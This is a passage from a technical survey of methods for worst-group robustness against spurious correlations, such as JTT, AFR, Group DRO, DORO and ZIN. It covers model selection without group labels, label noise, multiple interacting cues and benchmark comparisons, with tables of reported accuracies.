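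Qiu and colleagues measured AFR's training time at 6% above ERM's on average and JTT's at 205% above, or about three times as long as ERM. JTT trains only two networks, but it takes longer than two ERM runs because the strong penalty slows down the first network and repeating the examples that network misclassified enlarges the second training set.

Tuning widens the gap further. Once the features are stored, refitting the last layer takes less than a minute, so trying 20 settings of AFR takes little more compute than trying one, whereas JTT's second stage trains a new network for each setting. Methods that only refit the last layer can also start from a network that somebody else trained, although SELF needs an early checkpoint of that network as well.

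### How much depends on choosing the model

Every method above produces many candidate models, and the practitioner has to choose one. Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by tuning each of three methods twice on the validation set, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
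|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When JTT is tuned for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy is about the same as that of the ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues, which scored 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. It does worse than ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%. So JTT loses its advantage on these two datasets when group labels aren't used to select the model.

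With an upweight factor of 1, JTT is the same as ERM, which usually has the best average accuracy. Choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy therefore tends to favour settings that reduce JTT to ERM.

### How many labelled examples are enough

A group-labelled validation set can be small. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on random subsets of the standard validation sets. The counts of rare images in the next table are estimates from the full validation sets.

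| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds on land, about | JTT on Waterbirds | Blond men, about | JTT on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 133 | 86.7% | 182 | 81.1% |
| one fifth | 27 | 84.0% | 36 | 81.1% |
| one tenth | 13 | 86.9% | 18 | 81.1% |
| one twentieth | 7 | 76.0% | 9 | 82.2% |

On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images did as well as the full 1,199, but using half of the 119 lowered accuracy by about 11 points. The original table's caption attributes this drop to CelebA, but the table's figures clearly show that it is in the Waterbirds results.

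Thirteen images of waterbirds on land are enough to reject the bad candidates, because the candidates differ by more than 20 points. If a model's true accuracy on this group is 87%, an estimate from 13 images has a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 3 points for 133 images. With 7 images the standard error is 13 points, and a poor model can win by luck.

AFR needs even fewer labels. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues got nearly its full gain with 0.5% of the validation labels, or about five images. Five images give little information about four groups, so the result is better evidence that AFR is easy to tune than that such a small validation set is reliable. AFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is well above ERM's for every $\gamma$ from 0 to 30, so there are few bad values to avoid. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF also still performs well with 1% of the validation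 labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels should train on them instead of only tuning with them. Whether this works depends on the number of labels. With five labelled Waterbirds images, DFR overfits and does worse than ERM. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, AFR did better than DFR on three of four datasets when labels were scarce, but DFR overtook it on CelebA as the number of labels grew. More cues or classes multiply the number of groups, so both training and tuning need more labels.

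Labelling 119 photographs takes little effort, so the main obstacle to selection is the need to know the cue in advance.

### Selecting without group labels

Several rules try to select a model without using known groups. For each rule, the next table gives worst-group accuracy, first when the model is selected using known groups and then when it is selected by the rule. For AGRO, the figures are accuracy on waterbirds on land and on MultiNLI's negation group.

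| Selection rule | Trained with | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst class | MARLA | 90.7% → 90.1% | 85.0% → 82.8% | 72.9% → 71.6% | 69.6% → 69.7% |
| Worst inferred environment | EVaLS | 89.4% → 88.4% | 84.6% → 85.3% | out of scope | out of scope |
| Worst of XRM's groups | Group DRO | 86.5% → 88.1% | 88.3% → 89.1% | 73.8% → 72.2% | 73.4% → 72.1% |
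| Worst of AGRO's groups | AGRO | 96.2% → 96.2% | – | – | 82.3% → 82.3% |

Yang and colleagues' *Change is Hard* uses the simplest rule, which is to keep the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, meaning accuracy on its least accurate class. The rule requires only class labels and assumes that poor accuracy on a group will noticeably lower the accuracy of its whole class. In CelebA's validation set, men are 6% of the blond class, so a 40-point fall in their accuracy lowers the class's accuracy by only 2.4 points. In the Waterbirds validation set, half the waterbirds are on land, so the same fall for that group would lower the class's accuracy by 20 points.

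MARLA loses at most 2.2 points when the final model is selected by its performance on the worst class, but other methods lose far more. Gourabathina and colleagues tested several on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease. Selecting by worst class instead of by known groups cut JTT's score from 90.2% to 67.2% and AFR's from 87.6% to 52.7%. ERM scored 93.3% either way, so JTT and AFR did worse than ERM on this dataset even when group labels were used for selection.

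**Worst inferred environment.** To select a model, Ghaznavi and colleagues run EIIL on a part of the validation data that they have not trained on, divide its two environments by class, and keep the model with the best accuracy on the worst of the resulting groups. The rule relies on the environments containing different numbers of minority examples. On datasets with a spurious correlation, the minority's share of a class differed by 28.7 percentage points on average between the two environments. In the minority class of CivilComments, it differed by only 0.8 points, which is almost no help in selecting a model, so they exclude that dataset and MultiNLI. Where the rule applies, this is the cleanest comparison in the table because only the selection method changes. The losses in accuracy are within the variation between runs.

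**XRM's labels for the validation set.** XRM groups the validation examples the same way as the training examples, and the final model is the one that does best on its worst validation group. This selection rule therefore shares XRM's assumption that the easier feature is the misleading one. In XRM's row of the table, both the training groups and the selection rule change, so the loss of at most 1.6 points is the combined effect of doing without group labels in both steps.

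**The worst of AGRO's groups.** AGRO's grouper can assign validation examples to groups, and the model can then be selected by its performance on the worst of them. This did not lower AGRO's results on the two groups in the table, although its tuning had some help from known groups. In the same experiments, EIIL lost 18 points on waterbirds on land when the model was selected without known groups. Selecting by AGRO's groups works only if the grouper has found the failure that matters. If it missed a cue in training, it will miss the same cue in validation, and the score will look fine.

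### ProME's rule uses group labels

ProME, which splits examples at the median prototype margin, is one of the methods that use group labels to select the final model. Wang and colleagues save several versions of the network during training. For each version, they freeze the feature extractor and fit a new last layer on group-balanced validation data. They then rank the resulting models by worst-group validation accuracy. ProME does without group labels only when training the feature extractor.

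The idea behind the rule is sound, because the network that scores best before refitting may not score best afterwards. Suppose one saved network scores 80% on its worst group and 86% after refitting, while another scores 75% and then 90%. Selecting before refitting would keep the first network and give up four points of worst-group accuracy. The rule assumes that the validation labels identify the right groups, and it can't be used without those labels. Using the same labelled set to fit and to rank can also make a network whose features are easy to overfit look better than it is.

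### When some of the groups are known

In practice, people often know one cue and suspect others, but Group DRO doesn't protect groups that nobody has named. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a modest version of this claim. Any set of groups contains at least one that, if omitted, leaves Group DRO with either no advantage over ERM or worse performance than ERM on the omitted group. The result doesn't show which group that is or how much worse Group DRO does on it.

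Selecting models by the known groups has the same gap. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which a photograph determines the label, and a small picture below it carries two cues, its style and its colour. They gave the methods labels for style only and tested on groups defined by both cues. When colour agreed with the label 95% of the time, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 34.55% lower than that of a version given labels for both cues. EVaLS with style labels for selection did better, and EVaLS with no group labels did best. Incomplete group labels were worse than none in this case because they favoured models that relied less on style but still relied on colour.

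The gap is smaller on UrbanCars, where the methods also lacked labels for one of the two cues. Worst-group accuracy was 73.1% for Group DRO, 79.6% for DFR and 82.1% for EVaLS without labels, compared with 18.7% for ERM.

Gourabathina and colleagues ran a broader test with 9 combinations of dataset and known attribute. On CivilComments, they selected models using the groups for one identity and tested them on the groups for all identities.

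| Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments | Black known | LGBTQ known | Muslim known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| AFR | 38.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| JTT | 57.8% | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| Last layer refitted with balanced classes | 62.8% | 63.1% | 61.5% |
| Group DRO | 66.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| MARLA | 66.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% |

MARLA has the highest worst-group accuracy in six of the nine combinations, though its lead is often smaller than the variation between runs. Class balancing again accounts for most of the gain over ERM on CivilComments.

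The results on GRACE are more worrying. With age as the known attribute, 13 of the 15 alternatives to ERM scored below its 91.1%, several below 50%. Selection alone is unlikely to explain this. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, scored 92.3% with no group knowledge, 52.3% with age known and 88.3% with all groups known, and there is no obvious reason why partial knowledge should lower its score by 40 points. The same researchers' runs of SELF and EVaLS without group labels also scored only 43.6% and 58.3% on CelebA, far below the published 83.9% and 85.3%. SELF's published result used group labels for selection, which may explain part of its gap, but EVaLS's published result did not use them.

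## When the wrong groups are found

A method that works without group labels uses some signal in the data, usually a mistake or a high loss, to infer which feature misleads the model. This inference can be wrong because mislabelled and difficult examples also have high losses, and several cues can be active at once. More fundamentally, inputs and labels alone cannot determine which feature is spurious.

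### Two features that can swap roles

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with the two-class coloured digits from the EIIL experiments, which could have arisen in two ways. In the first, shape determines the label apart from 25% noise, and colour then follows the label at a rate that differs between two equally large environments. In the second, colour determines the label apart from 15% noise, and shape then follows the label at a varying rate.

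| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape account, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape account, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Shape account, pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Colour account, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour account, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Colour account, pooled | 75% | 85% |

Once the environments are pooled, the two accounts give the same frequency for every combination, because shape and colour match the label independently in both accounts. A learner that sees only the pooled images therefore has no evidence about which account is true, whereas anyone who knows which environment each image came from can tell, because the core feature matches the label at the same rate in every environment.

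Lin and colleagues built a dataset for each account and tested on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is the core feature | Test accuracy, colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

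EIIL relies on shape and ignores colour on both datasets, so it does well on one and badly on the other. Only IRM, which was trained with the environment labels, does well on both.

The example is an instance of a general theorem. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever the spurious features are related to the label, some other process generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, but with at least one of those features as a core feature. No algorithm that receives only inputs and labels can therefore be right about both processes.

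The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often a method will fail in practice. People know that the bird is the core feature in Waterbirds because they know what "waterbird" means, and the algorithm doesn't have that information.

### When side information settles the question

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses an extra variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A small network $\rho$ maps $Z$ to soft memberships in $K$ environments. Training then solves

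$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

where $\Phi$ selects features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone, and $R$ and $R_k$ are the losses overall and in environment $k$. If a separate classifier beats the shared one, the selected features relate to the label differently across environments, and the penalty grows. The network $\rho$ looks for the split that makes this penalty largest.

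Under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds exactly the core features if two conditions hold, and each condition is also necessary:

- No split based on $Z$ changes how the core features relate to the label.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on $Z$ does change how it relates to the label.

We can check both on the shape account. Knowing the colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label, and also knowing the environment lowers this to 0.595, so the penalty on colour is small but positive. Knowing the shape leaves 0.811 bits with or without the environment, so the penalty on shape is zero.

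The result changes if the split may also depend on the label. Dividing the images by whether colour matches the label removes all 0.610 bits, while dividing them by whether shape matches removes all 0.811 bits, so an unrestricted search would identify shape as the less stable feature. This is why Lin and colleagues list EIIL, which gives every example its own group membership, among the methods that violate the condition on core features. EIIL gets the right answer on these digits only because its reference model relies on colour.

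In a simulation where the spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time early on and 70% later, ZIN used time as $Z$. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4%, compared with 57.3% for ERM, 16.8% for EIIL and 85.5% for IRM with the true environments. Results on real datasets show how much ZIN's accuracy depends on the choice of $Z$. When classifying land cover in satellite data from a continent absent from training, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. Climate helps to predict land cover directly, so using it as $Z$ violates the condition on core features.

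On a CelebA task where the label is smiling and the spurious attribute is gender, worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% with one extra annotation to 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations is high cheekbones, which a smile can produce, so including it probably strains the same condition.

Knowing the environments isn't always enough either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that recovery is statistically impossible when the environments aren't diverse enough. Its criterion for identifiability requires every spurious component to be exposed by some difference between environments. If colour matched 85% of the labels in both environments of the shape example, it would look exactly as stable as shape.

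Methods without side information must rely on assumptions instead. EIIL, Learning from Failure and JTT assume that the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature, usually because that feature is easier to learn. This assumption failed for EIIL on digits with few flipped labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* assumes that the rule shared by most examples is the spurious one. These assumptions are often reasonable for image data, but the training set cannot confirm them.

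### Wrong labels in the error set

Even when the reference model relies on the cue, its mistakes can have other causes, such as wrong labels. Suppose that out of 10,000 training examples, 100 belong to a minority group with a misleading cue and another 200, all from the majority, are mislabelled. If the error set contains 90 of the minority examples and all 200 mislabelled ones, 69% of its weight goes to examples with wrong labels.

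Upweighting the error set by a factor of 50 gives a total weight of 290 × 50 + 9,710 = 24,210. The minority's share of that weight rises from 1% to 19%, as intended, but the share of examples with wrong labels also rises, from 2% to 41%.

Group DRO may do even worse if this error set is one group and all other examples are the other. A classifier that always follows the core feature matches only 31% of the labels in the error set. Random guessing matches 50% in both groups, so it scores better on the worst-group objective. With the logistic loss, a model that sees only the core feature minimises this objective by giving every example a probability of 0.5.

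The reference model's training time affects whether its errors on minority examples can be separated from its errors on mislabelled majority examples. Let the core feature contribute $c$ to the score of the class it indicates, and let the cue contribute $s$. A minority example has a margin of $c - s$, while a mislabelled majority example has a margin of $-c - s$, because both features contradict its label. The margins therefore differ by $2c$. Early in training, when JTT collects its error set, the model has learned the cue but little of the core feature, so $c$ is close to zero and the two margins are nearly equal.

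Images can be put in the wrong group even when the spurious attribute is labelled, because groups also depend on the class label, which can be wrong. If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land in Waterbirds were mislabelled as waterbirds, about 35 images would join the 56 waterbirds on land. Nearly 40% of the group that matters most would then be mislabelled landbirds.

### DORO: ignoring the highest losses

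*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) used COMPAS, a set of records for predicting reoffending, to measure the effect of outliers. They trained a small network with ERM, CVaR DRO and χ²-DRO, a relative of CVaR that limits the average squared change in the weights. Both DRO methods had lower accuracy than ERM, on average and on the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training.

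The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest ERM loss and retrained, doing this five times in total, which cut the training set from 5,049 to 4,049. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ERM but badly hurt both DRO methods. The flipping experiment is clearer evidence that label errors harm these methods. Removing the examples with the highest losses discards difficult examples along with mislabelled ones, as the researchers acknowledge, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing label errors alone.

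Their remedy, DORO, combines the two operations in every batch:

1. Compute the loss of each example and sort the losses.
2. Ignore the highest share $\epsilon$.
3. Apply the DRO objective to the rest.

With a batch of 100, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, DORO drops the two examples with the highest losses and trains on roughly the next ten. It can train on a dropped example in a later batch, when that example's loss has changed.

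| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA, 16 groups | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO raises worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, but several differences are smaller than the reported confidence intervals, which reach ±4.4 points. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2% for χ²-DRO on CelebA, contrary to the paper's claim that it improves in every case. Training also becomes steadier. With CVaR on CelebA, DORO reduced the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between passes from 21.5 to 16.8 points, though ERM's was only 8.6.

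DORO can discard the minority examples it is supposed to help. In the example with 10,000 training examples, ignoring the 2% with the highest loss works perfectly if every wrong label has a higher loss than every minority example. If wrong labels and minority examples are mixed evenly among the top 290, DORO drops about 138 wrong labels and 62 minority examples, and 69% of the 90 that remain still have wrong labels. Ignoring the top 3% removes all 290, including every minority example among them.

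Zhai and colleagues saw this pattern on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose as $\epsilon$ grew to 0.5% and then fell. Their smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, which left little margin for setting $\epsilon$ too high. They chose $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ and the final model using group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose a model without them.

The theory offers limited reassurance. If $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss and the smallest group has a share $\alpha$ of the data, the worst-group loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and

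$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

With a 1% minority and 2% noise, this is about 43σ, too large to be useful. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also criticises the algorithm for lacking a convergence guarantee, and reports that the algorithm's filtering can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

### Hard examples and rare classes

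If the 200 wrong labels were replaced with 200 correctly labelled but difficult examples, such as birds half hidden by leaves, the error set would again have 290 members, 69% of them irrelevant to the cue. Upweighting these examples is less harmful because it doesn't teach the model a false rule. If no model can get more than 60% of the difficult examples right, a model that gets all the minority examples right can score 72% on the error set, and one that gets them all wrong can score 41%, so the objective still favours the better model.

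The difficult examples use up weight that can't improve the result. Konti and colleagues address this by subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss. The difficult examples also make the error set a poor measure of accuracy on the minority, since the model that scores 72% may be right on every minority example. DORO can't separate difficult examples from minority examples any better than it can separate wrongly labelled ones.

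Rare classes produce high losses for yet another reason. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a linear model in which the features are independent of one another given the label. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives a feature that matches the label in a share $u$ of the examples an influence of

$$\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

on the score. The class proportions enter the score in the same form. A cue that matches 95% of the labels therefore counts for 2.94, and so does the advantage of a class that makes up 95% of the data. An ordinary example of the rare class starts with the same handicap as an example with a misleading background.

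Suppose the 200 other mistakes in the error set are ordinary members of a class with 300 examples. Upweighting the error set by a factor of 50 raises that class from 3% to about 42% of the training weight. This balances the classes, as JTT and EIIL do on CivilComments. The simplest way to check whether a method has found a cue at all is to compare it with plain class balancing.

### Several cues at once

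Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, argue that most work on spurious correlations assumes, on weak grounds, that the data contain only one. They built UrbanCars to test this. The background and the object beside the car each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25%, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. The training set has 8,000 images, so only 20 have two misleading cues. According to the paper's supplement, the two types of car are equally common, so class balancing can't explain gains on this dataset.

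Li and colleagues tested methods that use shortcut labels and methods that do not, including Group DRO, DFR, Learning from Failure, JTT and EIIL. They report that many of these methods reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on another. In Alavi's later runs on UrbanCars, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% with ERM to 71.2% and closed the gap for unusual backgrounds, but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

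Alavi's linear model shows how this can happen. In this example, the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, which gives it an influence of 2.2, and the background and the object each have an influence of 2.9. The table gives the margin for cars whose core feature is intact. A positive margin means a correct prediction.

| Misleading cues | Standard training | After removing reliance on the object | After removing reliance on both cues |
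|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Object only | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Background and object | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

When only the background misleads, the object still indicates the right class and cancels out the background's effect. Removing the object's influence also removes this accidental correction, so the model starts to fail on a group it used to get right. The lowest margin in each column never falls as more cues are removed. Worst-group accuracy can therefore improve while a particular group gets worse, so Li and colleagues report a separate gap for each cue.

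The same model suggests that methods that look for mistakes can miss a group that fails later. Among examples with an intact core feature, standard training fails only on the group where both cues mislead. An error set would therefore miss the two groups where only one cue misleads, and one of these starts to fail after a partial correction. Repeating the search after each correction may help. In one of Alavi's runs on bird photographs with two cues, a watermark showed up only after the method had corrected for the background.

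Alavi tested the explanation on those photographs by editing one cue at a time. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Removing reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on those where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% in the first case and to 85.8% in the second, and reached 98.2% with both cues removed. On pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, 97.6% of the significant changes were in the predicted direction.

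On the cats and dogs data, groups that were predicted to be unaffected lost 8.5 points, apparently because the cues had been helping the model classify images on which the core feature was unclear. According to the preprint, AI tools helped to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so independent replication would be especially useful.

Cues that nobody planted also appear in large datasets. Li and colleagues noticed that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the models tested lost an average of 10.7 points. They also tested a model trained on images with altered textures, which is a remedy for reliance on texture. The watermark raised that model's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with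 40 for the standard ResNet-50, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark. But its overall accuracy fell less, by 17.3 points rather than 26.7.

### Correcting several cues

Li and colleagues respond with Last Layer Ensemble, which applies a different image alteration for each known type of cue. It needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to list the types of cue first.

Alavi's method also alters images, and it can propose the cues itself by comparing descriptions of the model's failures and successes. With a library of exact edits to choose from, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on UrbanCars, compared with 86.9% for DFR. With edits from an image generator, it reached only 72.0%, and on CelebA it scored 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ERM. The library included edits matching the benchmarks' own cues, so the higher figure mainly shows how much a correct list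 of cues helps.

Automatic edits reintroduce wrong labels, because an edit that changes the bird but keeps its label creates a mislabelled image. If the core feature matches the label 99% of the time and one remaining cue matches it 95% of the time, Alavi's model tolerates such mistakes in about 4% of the edits, or in up to half if no cue remains. In the bird experiment, the worst-group accuracy of a model trained only on background edits fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were bad.

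It is less clear how cues interact in larger models. *MiMu* (2025), which studies transformers, reports that performance with several shortcuts falls between the results for each one alone. It suggests that a weak cue may reduce reliance on a strong one, but leaves the interaction an open question. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests only confirm that a model avoids the known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features. This is still true of much evaluation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* considers one confounder at a time but acknowledges that several can be active together.

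### What a little extra information buys

A second labelled sample can substitute for environment labels if the spurious correlation differs between the two samples. Under the shape account, colour matches 80% of the labels in one environment and 90% in the other. If someone already suspects colour and checks 100 images from each environment, the expected difference is about two standard errors. The comparison doesn't help with any cue whose correlation with the label is the same in both samples.

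Group labels for part of the training data help in a different way, by identifying the cue. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) uses group labels for about 10% of the examples, chosen at random. Its method, Worst-off DRO, considers every assignment of the remaining examples to groups that keeps each group's share of the data close to its known or estimated value, and trains on the assignment with the highest worst-group loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, this objective is an upper bound on the Group DRO objective with full labels.

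| Minority-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Adult (income) | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 13% | 68% | 45% |
| DRO on high losses, no group labels | 65% | 10% | 68% | 39% |
| Group DRO on the labelled 10% only | 44% | 36% | 67% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 39% | 71% | 49% |
| Group DRO with all labels | 83% | 50% | 82% | 80% |

The gains over ERM are modest except on the coloured digits. On Waterbirds, where the labelled sample contained only five examples of the smallest group, partial labels bring no advantage over DRO without any labels. Group assignment also still depends on high losses. Lokhande and colleagues show that their algorithm puts high-loss examples into small groups with large weights, so mislabelled examples will tend to end up there too. The limit on group size at least limits the damage. In the case with 10,000 training examples, a minority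 group held to a 1% share could contain only 100, compared with 290 in the error set.

The method avoids guessing anyone's actual group because the groups may be sensitive. Spread Spurious Attribute, by contrast, trains a predictor on the examples with group labels, uses it to guess the groups of the rest, and then trains a robust model on the result.

Concept images replace the labels with pictures of the cue itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, used an image generator to make 50 pictures of land backgrounds and 50 of water for Waterbirds. Their method, Concept DRO, has five steps:

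1. Train a reference model by ERM.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of pictures in the model's representation.
3. Score every training and validation image by its similarity to the resulting direction.
4. Split the scores into two clusters and combine them with the class labels to form groups.
5. Train with Group DRO and choose the final model by its accuracy on the worst inferred group.

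Concept DRO used a hundred generated images in place of group labels on the original images. It beat JTT in worst-group accuracy by 5 points on Waterbirds and 6.5 on CelebA. It also beat Spread Spurious Attribute by 1.7 and 1.3 points when that method had 5% of the validation labels, or about 60 images on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA.

Generated pictures can't replace knowledge of the spurious cue. Yang and colleagues asked the generator for bamboo, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes because they knew these were the backgrounds in the dataset. The pictures also don't protect against wrong labels. Concept DRO forms its groups from the inferred background and the given class, so a landbird on land that is labelled "waterbird" is still grouped with the waterbirds on land.

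## Gains and costs across kinds of shift and kinds of model

Most of the results so far come from four datasets and from researchers testing their own methods. *Change is Hard* is a broader comparison by Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models to test 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, four of them medical. They sorted the datasets by what changes between training and use.

### Four kinds of shift

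Their framework treats an input as core features $x_{\text{core}}$ plus attributes $a$, and splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which they assume stays the same. The attribute and class factors can both change. We can roughly estimate the attribute factor on Waterbirds by ignoring the bird and using overall shares. Land backgrounds appear in 74% of all training images, 95% of landbird images and 5% of waterbird images. A land background therefore multiplies the probability of "landbird" by about 1.28 and the probability of "waterbird" by about 0.07. In the test images, where the backgrounds are evenly split, both numbers should be 1.

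| Kind of shift | In training | In testing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | an attribute goes with one label | the attribute and the label are unrelated | water behind waterbirds |
| Attribute imbalance | some attribute values are much rarer than others | the values are equally common | negation, in 7% of MultiNLI pairs |
| Class imbalance | some labels are much rarer than others | the labels are equally common | blond people, in 15% of CelebA photographs |
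| Attribute generalisation | some attribute values never occur | those values do occur | objects on unfamiliar backgrounds |

Attribute generalisation isn't a subpopulation shift as defined in *WILDS*, which requires every group to be present in training. Group DRO can't address it, because reweighting has no effect on a group with no training examples.

A dataset can have several of these shifts at once. Yang and colleagues measure spurious correlation by the mutual information between attribute and label (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Calculated from the training counts, it is about 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI. Negation is a strong cue in MultiNLI, where 76% of the pairs that contain it are contradictions, but it is too rare to help much in predicting the labels overall. This is presumably why they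 classify MultiNLI as attribute imbalance rather than spurious correlation.

### Which shifts the algorithms help with

The next table gives worst-group accuracy when no group labels are available for training or validation. For each algorithm, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best by worst-class accuracy, and trained with it three times. Without group labels, Group DRO has to use the classes as its groups. Classifier retraining (CRT) trains a network by ERM and then refits its last layer with balanced classes.

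| Dataset | Shifts present | ERM | JTT | Group DRO on classes | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | correlation, attributes, classes | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CelebA | correlation, classes | 57.6% | 48.3% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | correlation | 82.1% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | correlation, attributes, classes | 50.1% | 57.9% | 59.2% | 61.8% |
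| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | attributes, classes | 41.7% | 60.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | classes | 80.4% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| CivilComments | attributes, classes | 63.2% | 51.0% | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| MultiNLI | attributes | 66.4% | 65.1% | 64.1% | 65.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | attributes | 68.6% | 64.9% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| NICO++ (photographs) | attributes, classes, unseen attributes | 35.0% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
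| ImageNetBG (photographs) | unseen attributes | 76.8% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Living17 (photographs) | unseen attributes | 27.7% | 28.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Average | | 59.9% | 60.1% | 64.5% | 66.1% |

The larger gains are all on datasets with a spurious correlation or class imbalance. On MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, where attribute imbalance is the only shift, all three alternatives score below ERM. On the datasets with unseen attributes, CRT gains 3.4 points on Living17 and 1.4 on ImageNetBG but loses 1.7 on NICO++, so Yang and colleagues' statement that the algorithms make no progress on unseen attributes is a little too strong for CRT.

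The averages also depend heavily on CheXpert, which accounts for 60% of Group DRO's total gain over ERM and 44% of CRT's. Without CheXpert, JTT's average would be 1.5 points below ERM's. Learning from Failure does even worse, averaging 52.9% over the 12 datasets and 13.7% on CheXpert. JTT and Learning from Failure both depend on group labels to choose their settings, and they had none here.

The medical results vary as much as the others. The task in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR is to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any pathology. Worst-group accuracy nearly doubled on CheXpert, but none of the 16 alternatives to ERM improved it by more than 0.1 points on MIMIC-CXR. The smallest group makes up 0.3% of the training set in CheXpert and 2.6% in MIMIC-CXR. CheXpert also has class imbalance, which these algorithms can correct.

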